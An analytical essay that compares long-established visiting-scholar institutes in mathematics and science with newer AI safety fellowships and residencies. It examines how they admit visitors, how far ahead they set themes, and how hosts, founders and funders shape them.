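# Visiting-scholar institutes in mathematics and science as models for AI safety residencies

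## Four visitor institutes and the AI safety programmes that resemble them

A visitor institute is a research institute where most researchers stay for a limited time and either keep a post elsewhere or leave to look for one. Mathematics and the sciences have had them for almost a century. Four of the best known are the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, England, the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, California, and the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico.

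AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. Its largest technical part, alignment, aims to make those systems act as intended. The field is young and universities offer few posts in it, so a funded stay of a few months can give a researcher the income, desk and colleagues that a department would otherwise provide. Several organisations now run such stays, and some are much like those at the four older institutes.

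### The four institutes

The siblings Louis Bamberger and Caroline Bamberger Fuld founded the Institute for Advanced Study in 1930 with a gift of $5 million. Its first director, the education reformer Abraham Flexner, wanted a small, quiet place where scholars had no administrative duties or predetermined goals. In the academic year 1933–34, it had five permanent professors, whom it calls Faculty, including Albert Einstein, and more than twenty visitors, according to the Institute's *Mission & History*. At the start of 2025–26, it had 259 visiting scholars, 26 permanent Faculty and 22 emeriti, according to *Zeynep Çelik Alexander*, the Institute's profile of one scholar. Most of the visitors are "Members", who stay for anywhere from one term to several years. The Faculty of each of the four Schools (Historical Studies, Mathematics, Natural Sciences and Social Science) choose that School's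 Members, according to the Institute's *Applying to IAS*. Members have no teaching or administrative duties and pursue their own research, which is often close to the interests of one of the Faculty but sometimes in an area that none of them covers. The Faculty also mentor the Members, who range from new postdocs to established experts, according to the Institute's *Faculty and Members 2025–2026* (2025).

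Cambridge won a national competition, held by Britain's science research council, for a mathematics institute. The Isaac Newton Institute's *In memory of Sir Michael Atiyah OM FRS FRSE 1929–2019* records that Atiyah became founding Director in 1990, while he was also Master of Trinity College and President of the Royal Society. Keith Moffatt, who coordinated one of the first two programmes, recalled that Atiyah had little time to spare and that much of the work fell to his deputy, Peter Goddard. The first two programmes ran side by side from July to December 1992, Moffatt's on dynamo theory and the other on low-dimensional topology and quantum field theory. Themed programmes, which each spend weeks or months on one research subject, are still the core of the Institute's work. Outside researchers, called "organisers", propose and lead each programme, and a scientific committee decides which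 proposals to accept. The seven organisers of the 2023 programme on the physics of living matter came from Sheffield, Leiden, Los Angeles, Bristol, Houston, Tokyo and North Carolina, and none held a post at Cambridge. The Institute usually runs two programmes at once. Its *Annual Report 2023-2024* lists 821 programme participants in the year to July 2024, and another 2,326 people on the lists for its workshops, which mostly last a week.

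In December 2009 the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, asked a group of leading computer scientists what their field most needed, and they put a large institute for exchanging ideas at the top of the list. Sampath Kannan, a member of the panel that later picked Berkeley as the site, told the foundation he thought most theorists were pursuing their research alone (Simons Foundation, *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing*). The Simons Institute was founded in 2012 with a $60 million grant from the foundation (Yang, *$60 million Simons Foundation grant to launch theory of computing institute*, 2012), and by the spring of 2014 it had more than 100 long-term visitors (Simons Foundation, *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing Opens in Berkeley*, 2014). It usually runs two themed programmes a semester and several more over the summer, with about 80 people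 in each (The Daily Californian, *A game changer*, 2023), but the number varies. For fall 2026 it advertised fellowships on two programmes, one on spectral theory and one on pseudorandomness and expander graphs (Simons Institute, *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Fall 2026*, 2025), and for spring 2027 on one, on symmetry in computation (Simons Institute, *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Spring 2027*, 2026). Its latest call for proposals also invited one-year programmes, summer "clusters" and, for the first time, short intensive programmes within a semester (Simons Institute, 2026).

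George Cowan, a chemist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, founded the Santa Fe Institute in 1984 with seven other scientists, five of them also from Los Alamos. They studied complex systems, such as economies and ecosystems, whose behaviour arises from many interacting parts. They wanted an institute without departments or tenured posts, so that people and ideas would keep turning over. The Santa Fe Institute's *SFI welcomes four new external researchers* sums this up as "People over programs". In a 2025 job advertisement, the institute reported averages of 12 resident faculty, 17 postdoctoral fellows, more than 100 external faculty and 1,000 visitors a year. External faculty have a lasting tie to the institute but hold their main post elsewhere. Ten joined in 2025, including an architect, several biologists and a vice-president of Google, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *SFI welcomes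 new 2025 external professors* (2025), and the whole group links the institute to more than 70 others.

### Three patterns

These institutes differ most in how they admit people. In Princeton, the Faculty choose individuals. In Cambridge and at the Simons Institute, a committee or directorate first chooses a subject, and people are then chosen to fit it. Santa Fe is distinctive in offering an affiliation with no fixed end, which may involve only a few weeks a year on site.

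The Princeton arrangement, which we can call individual membership, depends heavily on the permanent staff, who must be able to choose good visitors across a whole discipline and be interesting enough to make the visit worthwhile. Its advantage is that nobody has to agree in advance on which subject is ready for progress, and a Member who loses faith in a project can drop it and start another. However, two people who arrive in the same term may have little to say to each other.

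A themed programme solves that problem directly, since everyone in the building works on the same subject. It also lets an institute cover a field in which it has no professors, because the organisers bring the expertise. The weakness is that people come and go. The 140 participants in the Newton Institute's living-matter programme spent a total of 4,870 days there, an average of 35 days each, or about a fifth of the roughly six-month programme. People who stay for most of a programme are therefore a minority even at an institute built for long programmes. Across the year, the Newton Institute's programme participants still averaged 33 days each, compared with fewer than five for workshop participants.

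The Santa Fe Institute works as a network. It has a thousand visitors a year and a dozen resident faculty, so most visits must be short, and the institute relies on the same people coming back. This breadth costs the institute little because universities and companies keep paying the external faculty's salaries. But a network needs something at its centre that busy people will keep travelling to, and a new institute does not start with that.

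None of the four follows exactly one pattern. Princeton's School of Mathematics runs a special year on a chosen theme (algebraic and geometric combinatorics in 2024–25) alongside its ordinary memberships, and about half of each year's scholars in the School of Social Science work on a designated theme. The Santa Fe Institute's postdoctoral fellows are much like Princeton Members, since they can stay for up to three years and set their own research agenda. The patterns are better seen as ways to run a stay than as types of institution, and a small residency could combine two of them.

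### Kinds of AI safety programme

AI safety programmes fall into three groups, and what separates them is how far along the researcher is and who supplies the project.

Training fellowships take a cohort of people entering the field, and a mentor supplies or shapes each person's project. Examples include the MATS fellowship (from "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars") and the Astra Fellowship at Constellation, an independent AI safety research centre in Berkeley. Astra pairs emerging researchers with senior advisers in technical safety, governance, strategy or field-building.

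Visiting fellowships are for people already in the field. Through its fellowship, Constellation pays full-time AI safety researchers to work from its building for three to six months, with only light structure.

Residencies for experienced researchers, such as the MATS Residency, give the most independence. Residents already have a research record and mainly work on their own projects.

Only the training fellowship has no close counterpart among the main activities of the four institutes. Members in Princeton and fellows in Santa Fe do have mentors, and Flexner's founding statement included training successors, but visitors bring their own research questions, whereas in a training fellowship the question often comes from the mentor. This difference affects almost everything else about a programme, including what makes a good applicant or a good result, so designers should be cautious about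 applying lessons from training fellowships to residencies, or the reverse.

Programme names are a poor guide to how the programmes work. Constellation alone has used "residency" for three different things. Its earlier list of programmes described the Constellation Residency as a year-long salaried position in which experienced researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs did self-directed work. The same list included a one-month "collaborative residency", in which participants worked together to explain how the internals of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, produce particular behaviours. The Generator Residency, which began in the summer of 2026, lasts three months and takes "AI safety generalists". The Visiting Fellowship, despite its name, is a residency in the ordinary sense of a funded stay on site to do one's own work.

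From here on, "residency" has that ordinary sense except in programme names. By this measure, the month on model internals was closer to a small themed programme, and the year-long Constellation Residency was the closest the centre has come to offering a Princeton membership. Constellation's current list includes the two fellowships, the Generator Residency, an incubator for new organisations and general hosting, but not the year-long residency. Programmes in this field change quickly. Astra, for example, was among the "past programs" on the earlier list and has since returned.

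### How to tell copying from resemblance

An AI safety programme that hosts visiting researchers in Berkeley may have been modelled on the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. But anyone with a building, a grant and no power to create permanent jobs would also arrive at short stays with a desk and a stipend. So each feature of an AI safety programme gets one of three verdicts.

- *Documented copying*: the founders have stated, in a document or on the record, where they took the feature from.
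- *Resemblance*: an older institute and an AI safety programme both have the feature, and there is no evidence that one took it from the other.
- *Not adopted*: the older institutes have the feature and AI safety programmes do not.

Evidence that one institute copied another has to come from the one that did the copying. The Institute for Advanced Study says it inspired many institutes around the world, and it is probably right, but this does not show which of them adopted which features. A shared person is not enough evidence either. Peter Goddard did much of the early work at the Newton Institute and later became Director of the Institute for Advanced Study, yet the two institutes still admit visitors on different principles.

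Constellation does not credit any earlier institute in its programme descriptions, so any likeness between its fellowships and the older institutes counts here as resemblance rather than borrowing. The same applies to MATS and every other AI safety programme unless its founders have named a model. This standard is fairly demanding and will miss some real borrowing, since people seldom write down where they got the idea for a visitor scheme. But wrongly claiming that a programme borrowed from a famous institute seems worse, because donors and applicants could easily be misled into crediting the programme with that institute's record of Nobel laureates and Fields medallists.

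Constellation's Visiting Fellowship shows why these programmes should be judged feature by feature. Like a Princeton membership, it brings in established researchers for a limited stay and lets them direct their own work. But Flexner wanted to free scholars from their ordinary duties, while Constellation's earlier description of the fellowship had professionals "continuing their work" from its offices, among new colleagues. The Constellation Residency came closer to the Princeton model, but its self-directed work had to fall within one of the centre's focus areas, a limit Princeton Members don't have. Flexner defended this freedom in a 1939 essay, "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge". One of his examples was non-Euclidean geometry, which mathematicians developed with no application in view and which Einstein's theory of relativity later depended on. Funders who accept this argument must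 be willing to wait, possibly for decades, and people who fund AI safety because they expect dangerous systems soon have a reason to refuse.

The themed programme shows the least sign of adoption so far, at least at Constellation, where no current programme invites outside organisers to propose a subject and lead a group through it. Like a themed programme, the month on model internals had one subject, a group of researchers working on it together, and a host that helped to run the project, but it had no standing call for proposals. Such a call lets the Newton and Simons Institutes move on to a new subject every few months without hiring anyone to lead it.

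## Setting the theme and the lead time

Anyone starting a residency has to decide first whether it will have one theme, several at the same time or none. Mathematics institutes and AI safety programmes differ most in their lead time, the gap between choosing a theme or a person and the start of the visit. The Newton Institute settles its programmes two or three years ahead. One AI safety organisation closed applications for two of its 2026 cohorts six weeks before they began.

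### One theme, several or none

The Santa Fe Institute has no formal programmes, so it never has to predict which subject will be active in two years. Newcomers there can talk to returning external faculty. A new residency has no such faculty, so without a theme, a dozen residents could easily end up working separately.

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton sets a theme for only some of its mathematics visitors. Its School of Mathematics takes about 85 Members a year and keeps about 20 of those places for people who want to take part in a themed special year, according to the Institute's *Applying for Membership in the School of Mathematics*. Most of the others can work in any area of mathematics or theoretical computer science, so about three quarters of the year's Members lose nothing if the theme disappoints. The theme for 2025–26 was arithmetic geometry, Hodge theory and o-minimality,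 a topic from mathematical logic, and Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto was the Distinguished Visiting Professor. Special-year Members can be at any stage of their careers, with or without a stipend, and may come for a single term.

The Newton and Simons Institutes usually run several themes side by side. Abrahams (2019), then the Newton Institute's director, described in *Isaac Newton Institute for Mathematical Sciences* two or three parallel programmes with 20 to 30 people on each. A 2015 decision to run three at once more often had brought the total to as many as nine in a calendar year. His successor, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote in the institute's 2023–24 report that the three programmes of late 2023 had "surprising synergies", because people who would not normally have met found that they were working on similar mathematical questions. She was judging her own institute, but the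 claim is easy to believe because the programmes' subjects already overlapped. One was on the physics of living matter, another on how animals and cells move, and the third on uncertainty in models of soft and biological materials.

The Simons Institute's two programmes for autumn 2026, on spectral theory and on pseudorandomness and expander graphs, are even more closely related. An expander is a network that is well connected despite having few links, and the usual measure of how well connected it is comes from its spectrum. The institute asks proposers for any timing preferences, which gives it some room to schedule related subjects in the same semester. It also encourages them to ask its leadership for a first opinion on the topic before the deadline.

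Parallel themes need enough people, though. A residency with twelve places and two themes would have six people on each, and one early departure would weaken that group. A small programme can realistically choose between a single theme and the Princeton mixture.

### From proposal to programme at the Newton Institute

Organisers can propose an Isaac Newton Institute programme in any branch of the mathematical sciences, including projects that reach into biology, economics or medicine. The institute offers to help develop their ideas "without prejudicing the final outcome" (*Call for Proposals*, 2024). The listed scope includes computer science, so a programme on the mathematics of AI safety would probably be eligible.

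Proposers can ask for four weeks, four months or six months. *The Isaac Newton Institute for Mathematical Sciences call for proposals*, a notice from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, gives annual deadlines of 31 January and 31 July. The Scientific Steering Committee meets after each deadline. In July 2024 it had eleven members, including the chair, Helen Wilson of University College London. Four members worked abroad, in Austria, Italy, Denmark and France, and only two besides the institute's director held Cambridge posts. Members' terms ended in different years, so the membership changed gradually.

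Before the committee recommends a good proposal, the director usually passes comments back and forth between the committee and the proposers. The committee may well consider the proposal again at a second meeting, which adds about six months. A separate Management Committee controls the budget and advises the director on appointing the organisers.

Abrahams gave the criteria as great scientific merit, a place at the forefront of current developments where "a significant scientific breakthrough can be expected", work within or across disciplines, and leaders and participants of the highest quality. The Isaac Newton Institute's *World-Beating Mathematics Research* (2018), a set of slides from a talk to women mathematicians, said that programmes should aim at "breakthroughs rather than consolidation" and also listed the quality of a programme's structure. A proposal therefore has to argue that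 its subject is about to advance, and show who would lead the programme, who would come and how the months would fit together.

The programme then starts two or three years later. For example, CIM's *six-month INI research programme* (2023), a notice that reached mathematicians in Portugal, gives 31 July 2023 as the deadline for bids for six-month slots in 2025–26. The committee wants subjects on the verge of a breakthrough but has to choose them years in advance, and the breakthrough may happen somewhere else before the programme starts.

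### How much notice is enough

Other mathematics institutes work with shorter lead times. The *Call for Research Programmes 2027* from the Bernoulli Center in Lausanne set a deadline of 31 March 2026 for programmes of two to nine weeks during 2027, so the earliest could start nine months later. The Simons Institute (2026) asked for proposals by 15 June 2026 for autumn 2027 onwards, about fourteen months ahead. The same call covers its new short, intensive programmes, so they need the same notice. The *Call for Proposals* from BIRS, the Banff research station in Canada, set a September 2025 deadline for five-day workshops in 2027, at least fifteen months ahead.

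The length of an event does not explain the length of the wait, since Banff needs more notice for five days than Lausanne does for nine weeks. Some of the wait is administrative. The International Centre for Mathematical Sciences (ICMS) in Edinburgh sends every proposal to outside reviewers, decides within four months of the deadline and estimates that a workshop typically takes twelve months to organise, about sixteen months in total, according to its *Assessment of proposals and selection criteria*. Yet ICMS's *Research Workshops* invites applications for 2028 and 2029, and much of any wait beyond sixteen months is presumably spent waiting for the building to be free.

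Long notice does have advantages. A professor who wants to be away for a semester has to arrange leave and find someone to cover their teaching, and may have a family to move. The best-known people in a field are also booked up earliest, so organisers who ask early get more of them. A committee that meets twice a year can compare a batch of proposals on different subjects and send the promising ones back for more work. An institute that accepted good ideas as they came in would find this harder, because it would judge each idea on its own.

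But the first two of these advantages are possible with less than a year's notice. Applications for membership of Princeton's School of Mathematics close on 1 December, about nine months before the next academic year, and the School still fills its places, including those for researchers on sabbatical. The Newton Institute recruits for its workshops at even shorter notice. *Workshop "Frontiers in Complexity Lower Bounds"* (Oliveira, 2026) announced in mid-May a workshop opening on 7 September 2026, with registration open until 19 July. Choosing the subject and waiting for a slot take two or three years.

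The case for short notice is that a field can change between the choice of a theme and the start of the program. Directors of the mathematics institutes funded by the US National Science Foundation stress how fast they can react. In *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026), Sergei Gukov of the American Institute of Mathematics described a coming series of workshops on AI in number theory, algebra and analysis, and Brendan Hassett of the institute at Brown University called the institutes "nimble and responsive". One of the institutes published the article, so it is probably somewhat promotional. The quick responses it describes also tend to be workshops of about a week, which are much easier to arrange than a semester-long program.

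The same article has a good example of the opposite approach, which is to choose a theme several years ahead of its field, so that long notice does little harm. Nearly two decades ago the computer scientist Yann LeCun and others began organising workshops on machine learning at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles. These led to a summer school on deep learning in 2012, the year the method took off. LeCun said that the school "jump-started a community" and drew in many young mathematicians. He sat on the institute's scientific advisory board at the time, so he is not a neutral source, but the dates support his claim.

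### When the field moves during the programme

The autumn of 2026 provided an unusually clean test of choosing a theme years ahead. The Isaac Newton Institute had scheduled a programme on the logical foundations of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computational problems need. The programme's poster, *Logical Foundations of Complexity Theory*, gives its dates as 1 September to 18 December, but a June announcement of one of its workshops, *Workshop on Logical Foundations of Complexity Theory* (Buss, 2026), has it ending on 12 December. The seven organisers came from Warwick, San Diego, Prague, Copenhagen, Columbia, Oxford and Imperial College London. At the institute's usual notice, they would have written their proposal in 2023 or 2024.

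On 26 October, the Monday after the second of the programme's three workshops ended, OpenAI released a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Complexity theorists had relied on this hypothesis since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula is a string of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations. The hypothesis was that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ, where n is the number of variables.

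*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the result. Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes time 2^(k·n·log log n/√(log n)) for some constant k. The ratio of log log n to √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every positive c. The hypothesis therefore fails, and so does a stronger version of it.

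By Wednesday Anthropic had released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A month later, in the last weeks of the Newton programme, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) gave an even simpler refutation. A committee that meets twice a year could not have assembled a group in time to work on this, and the Newton Institute had one in place only by luck.

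The refutation mostly did not spoil the theme, because the organisers had chosen a broad one. Their poster described a "renewed attack" on what efficient computation can do and on what mathematicians can prove about it. It listed P versus NP, the security of modern cryptography, provably correct learning algorithms and the difficulty of searching for proofs. Fortnow's post shows that the new algorithm is far from settling P versus NP. The algorithm gives nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

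A narrower programme would have suffered much more. Many results show that if the hypothesis holds, some other problem has no fast algorithm. One of them implied that the best way to find a group of k points in a network that are all linked to one another was essentially to try every group. These conclusions may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. A semester devoted to deriving more of them would have looked sensible in 2024 but would have lost its main assumption two months in.

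The organisers do not seem to have published anything about how they responded, so the case is more useful for learning how to choose a theme than how to run one. They could have responded at the third workshop, on bridges between proofs, communication and computation, which was due to start on 30 November, five weeks after the news. But for the formal follow-up, OpenAI arranged to work with Russell Impagliazzo, Mohan Paturi and Ryan Williams on verifying and studying the proof, and none of them was an organiser of the Cambridge programme.

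Another Newton programme shows how organisers can make room for recent developments. The institute's 2023–24 report already had the programme, on geometric spectral theory, on its schedule. On 20 and 21 April 2026 the programme held a round table on AI in spectral geometry, according to Talks.cam's *Isaac Newton Institute Seminar Series*. The speakers included a researcher from Google DeepMind, and the talks covered an AI-assisted proof and writing mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The second day ended with two and a half hours of discussion. The round table has the code of a seventh workshop but fell between the third and the fourth, which suggests that the organisers added it late. If so, they fixed the subject and the core participants years ahead and settled some of the content only months ahead. A residency could do this deliberately by leaving a few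 weeks and part of the budget unassigned.

### AI safety as a theme

Mathematics institutes have hosted themed programmes on AI safety. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran one, which it called a focus period, from 3 November to 12 December 2025. The institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* gives as the reason that many mathematicians want to contribute to the field "but lack a clear entry point". The organisers, Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson, made it a primary aim to set out guiding questions in consultation with experts at the forefront of AI development. They also wanted to bring together some of the most interesting people in a young field.

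Most of the thirty sessions listed for the six weeks were lectures. Cole Wyeth, of the University of Waterloo, gave a series that began with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours the simple ones. Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University and DeepMind, gave two lectures on a mathematical theory that builds on the same idea to describe a perfectly rational learning agent. Several speakers covered singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how models such as neural networks learn. Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke about mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out how a network arrives at its outputs.

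Vanessa Kosoy gave seven of the thirty sessions, on topics that ranged from efficient learning algorithms to Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. In her last talk, she argued that aligning a superintelligence will take mathematically rigorous conceptual breakthroughs, and explained where the earlier lectures fitted in. Anyone who stayed throughout would have seen one research agenda in unusual depth, but visitors who came for a week hoping for a survey of the field would have got less from it.

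Three sessions were for questions. Edmund Lau of the UK AI Security Institute answered them in the second week, with Murfet as chair. Lau had a leading role in the learning-theory part of that institute's call for alignment research and could tell mathematicians what the people commissioning research wanted, so his session was probably the most direct entry point. Hutter and Wyeth took questions together the following week. In the last week Beba Cibralic, a researcher at the think tank RAND who was speaking in a private capacity, took questions on AI policy.

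The schedule suited newcomers less well. There were five sessions in the first two weeks and twelve in the last. Simon Pepin Lehalleur introduced singular learning theory on 9 December, three days before the end and nearly three weeks after Lau's research talk on the subject. "Making sense of alignment agendas" was held the day before his introduction. Since the programme was meant as an entry point, both sessions would have been better in the first week.

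The results of the focus period are hard to judge. The institute's page on it has abstracts and links to a few recordings, but no papers and no list of the guiding questions. Papers may still appear, since collaborations often take a year or more to publish. But six weeks is enough time to produce a list of questions, which would also have given mathematicians who weren't in Sydney a place to start.

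The Simons Institute and IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal, held a shorter event, a workshop in Berkeley from 14 to 18 April 2025, as part of a semester on large language models and transformers. According to IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, it covered how to ensure that a superintelligent language model stays safe and aligned with humans, and theories that might support such a guarantee. Yoshua Bengio, Siva Reddy, Sasha Rush and Umesh Vazirani organised it. There were 23 talks and one panel, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alignment Research Center and universities. Murfet and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser spoke there and again in Sydney that autumn.

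The two events suit different needs. The workshop had almost as many talks in five days as Sydney had in six weeks, which left little time for starting new work. But it took place during a semester on language models, so people who had come to Berkeley to study them could also attend talks on controlling them. Putting a safety week inside a larger theme also avoids the long wait for a separate slot. A proposal for a full semester on safety would have had to compete with every other subject in theoretical computer science.

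### Six weeks' notice

AI safety organisations mostly choose their own calendars, and some have a strong reason to hurry. Iliad, which runs programmes in applied mathematics for alignment, already had a cohort starting in September 2026 when it announced three more to begin before the end of the year. Applications closed on 21 September for the cohort that began on 2 November, and on 19 October for the one that began on 1 December. Iliad (2026) explained that "timelines are short", meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon, and concluded that the sooner new people join the field the better.

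The argument for a short lead time is sound as far as it goes. If someone thinks there is an even chance that alignment research starting three years from now will come too late to matter, a programme with three years' notice is worth about half as much to them as the same programme today. A quick programme could therefore be the better choice even if it were otherwise noticeably worse than a slow one.

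Iliad could move fast partly because it didn't have to choose a subject, since its fellowships always cover the same broad area and mentors guide the projects. It was also expanding to meet existing demand, citing the number and quality of the applicants it already had. An organisation opening its first programme at six weeks' notice would be taking a much bigger risk.

Short notice narrows the range of people who can come. A student between degrees or a researcher who has just left a job can move in six weeks, but someone lecturing that autumn usually can't. This matters less for a training fellowship like Iliad's than for a residency that wants established mathematicians to try safety research for a term. Announcing a fixed date and a broad subject about nine months ahead would probably be enough for them, with a few places held back for people who can come at once.

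## Choosing a host, permanent staff and funders

Organisers of an AI safety residency can place visitors in an existing mathematics institute, a new institute or an office shared by several safety groups. The choice affects how universities regard the stay, who can sponsor a visa, how close the visitors get to AI companies and how much money is left for research.

### An existing mathematics institute

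The Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, decided to add AI safety posts to its existing work. It partnered with Principles of Intelligence, which pairs researchers from other fields with AI safety mentors. They advertised two-year postdoctoral fellowships in mathematics for AI safety, with a first round of selection in February 2026. According to the institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI*, the fellows will work on rigorous foundations for interpretability.

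Several of the suggested topics use tools from physics. Mean field theory replaces the interactions between a network's many units with an average effect, and the renormalization group describes a system at coarser and coarser scales. Other topics include learning theory, data attribution (tracing a model's behaviour to the examples it learned from) and the "learning landscape" (how a network's error varies across all its possible settings). The institute encourages candidates to interpret these topics broadly, and accepts PhDs in mathematics, statistics, physics, computer science or neuroscience.

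Staff at mathematics institutes can judge a proof but often can't judge whether the result would make an AI system safer. The partnership addresses this weakness by giving fellows mentors from mathematics as well as safety researchers affiliated with Principles of Intelligence, the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, and the Vector Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The two-year posts will be much longer than a residency and are closest to Santa Fe's postdoctoral fellowships. They suit people who need to be able to apply to mathematics departments afterwards without seeming to have left the subject.

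This is also a cheap way to start. Each fellow's salary is CAD$70,000–90,000 a year, or CAD$140,000–180,000 over the two years, and the host already has a building, seminars and administrators. An established host can usually help with visas too. Many visiting scholars enter the United States on a J-1 visa, which requires a sponsor approved by the State Department. A new organisation must either seek that approval or find a partner that has it. Some hosts, including the Institute for Advanced Study, also have their own housing.

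The other advantage is reputation. *The Infinity Project*, from the think tank IFP, proposes a contest in which existing mathematics institutes would compete for money to build AI tools for mathematics, and argues that such an effort "requires the trust of the community". Trust also matters for a safety residency, because a professor deciding whether to spend a sabbatical on an unfamiliar subject has reason to prefer a place where colleagues have already spent theirs.

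Contact with AI companies is possible at these institutes but tends to be brief. The Sydney focus period had a speaker from Anthropic. In March 2026 the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) in Los Angeles held a full day with OpenAI, including a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's Mark Chen. The subject was how AI models speed up discovery, according to IPAM's *Accelerating Math and Theoretical Physics with AI*. A day of talks is useful for meeting people but too short to learn how a company trains or tests its models.

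A guest programme also depends on its host's priorities. The Fields fellowships are conditional on funding, and three of the four research themes at the centre that houses them concern AI tools for mathematicians. Safety comes under the fourth, the "mathematical study and advancement of AI", which the centre could pursue without doing any safety work.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks to humanity, is the best-known case of a host withdrawing its support. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, a proposal for a new AI governance institute, Wallsten (2026) reports that the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, froze its fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew contracts in 2023. The university closed it in April 2024. The institute blamed administrative friction, and some accounts also mention controversies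 about its director. Lack of money was not the main problem, since the institute had won a grant of up to £13.3 million in 2018. A residency inside a larger institution should therefore get a written agreement on who controls its fundraising and contracts before it hires anyone.

### RESI

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a new non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs; Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute.

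RESI's founders want AI safety to develop as cryptography did. People repeatedly broke and patched early ciphers. Researchers then defined security precisely and invented tools, such as public-key encryption, that met the definitions under explicit mathematical assumptions. RESI aims to do the same for superintelligence by stating a safety property in advance and then designing a mechanism whose guarantee people can analyse before deployment. Its planned results include proofs that some kinds of safety are impossible, and studies of whether guarantees still hold when models, tools, people and institutions combine.

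This works only if "safe" can have such a definition. An encryption scheme has one narrow job, and cryptographers can write down what an attacker is able to do. An AI system that acts in the world has many jobs, and the harm it might do is much harder to list. The founders reply that security also looked unclear before anyone defined it, which is a fair point, but many other unclear ideas have stayed that way. A guarantee is also only as good as its assumptions, as complexity theorists found in October when the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed.

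RESI plans to organise its research in working groups, each with one or more leaders who will decide how it runs. It has not chosen the topics or the leaders, but the initial directions may include verification, incentives, modular designs, cryptographic mechanisms and law. If some leaders come from outside RESI, they would have much the same role as the organisers of a Newton Institute programme.

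RESI also promises "an active visitor program", and expects visitors to keep it in touch with the leading AI companies. Visitors would therefore have more duties than at Princeton, where a Member's only duty is their own research. This expectation could also conflict with RESI's commitment to share ideas early and openly, because company researchers usually have to keep their most relevant knowledge confidential. They could still take RESI's ideas back to their companies, which may be more valuable than what they can share with RESI. Early sharing is also a risk for junior researchers, since someone else may publish first, and RESI says it will actively support their credit and careers.

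### MAISI

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), in the San Francisco Bay Area, was announced in early September and will begin its first full research semester in January 2027. Jacob Tsimerman, the Toronto mathematician who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, is a co-founder and its scientific director. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has provided an initial $10 million.

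Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that MAISI will run learning seminars, research seminars, working groups and guest lectures, and collaborate with other safety organisations. Tsimerman wants newcomers to learn the existing theories quickly. Where necessary, the institute will skip peer review and publish through lecture notes and blogs. Tsimerman said that MAISI isn't interested in credit and would be "thrilled to be scooped". A tenured professor can easily accept that, and MAISI is mainly inviting professors, but it would be a bad arrangement for a postdoc who needs publications to get a job.

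MAISI's semester, in which faculty work on one subject in one place, is the closest any AI safety organisation has come to a Simons Institute programme. The main difference is that MAISI's own directors seem to set the subject, rather than outside organisers. MAISI also gave about four months' public notice, which is very short for professors who have to arrange leave, so its first semester will probably depend on people who already had leave or whom the founders had approached privately.

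MAISI has no affiliation with any company, but Tsimerman joined OpenAI before MAISI was announced. After winning the medal in July, Tsimerman announced a move to San Francisco to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Rieger (2026) reports in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* that Tsimerman thought the best place for such work was inside a machine learning lab. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Mathematics* (2026), the page for an event filmed on 11 August, lists Tsimerman as a member of the company's research staff. MAISI was announced less than a month later. Hemmadi mentions that Tsimerman took leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI, and presents MAISI as a bridge between mathematicians and AI developers, but neither Hemmadi nor Be Giant reports whether Tsimerman kept the OpenAI job.

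An institute can be legally independent of a company that employs its scientific director. The director helps decide what thirty visitors study, and may know things about OpenAI's models that an employee is not allowed to share with them. Some mathematicians already had doubts, and the German magazine Spektrum reports in *Zukunft der Mathematik* that the move to OpenAI drew harsh criticism. MAISI could resolve much of this concern by publishing its directors' outside posts and its rules on conflicts of interest.

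### Did either founder copy an older institute?

Goldwasser has directed the Simons Institute, and Tsimerman was Distinguished Visiting Professor for Princeton's special year in 2025–26. Both very probably learned something about running a visitor programme from these older institutes.

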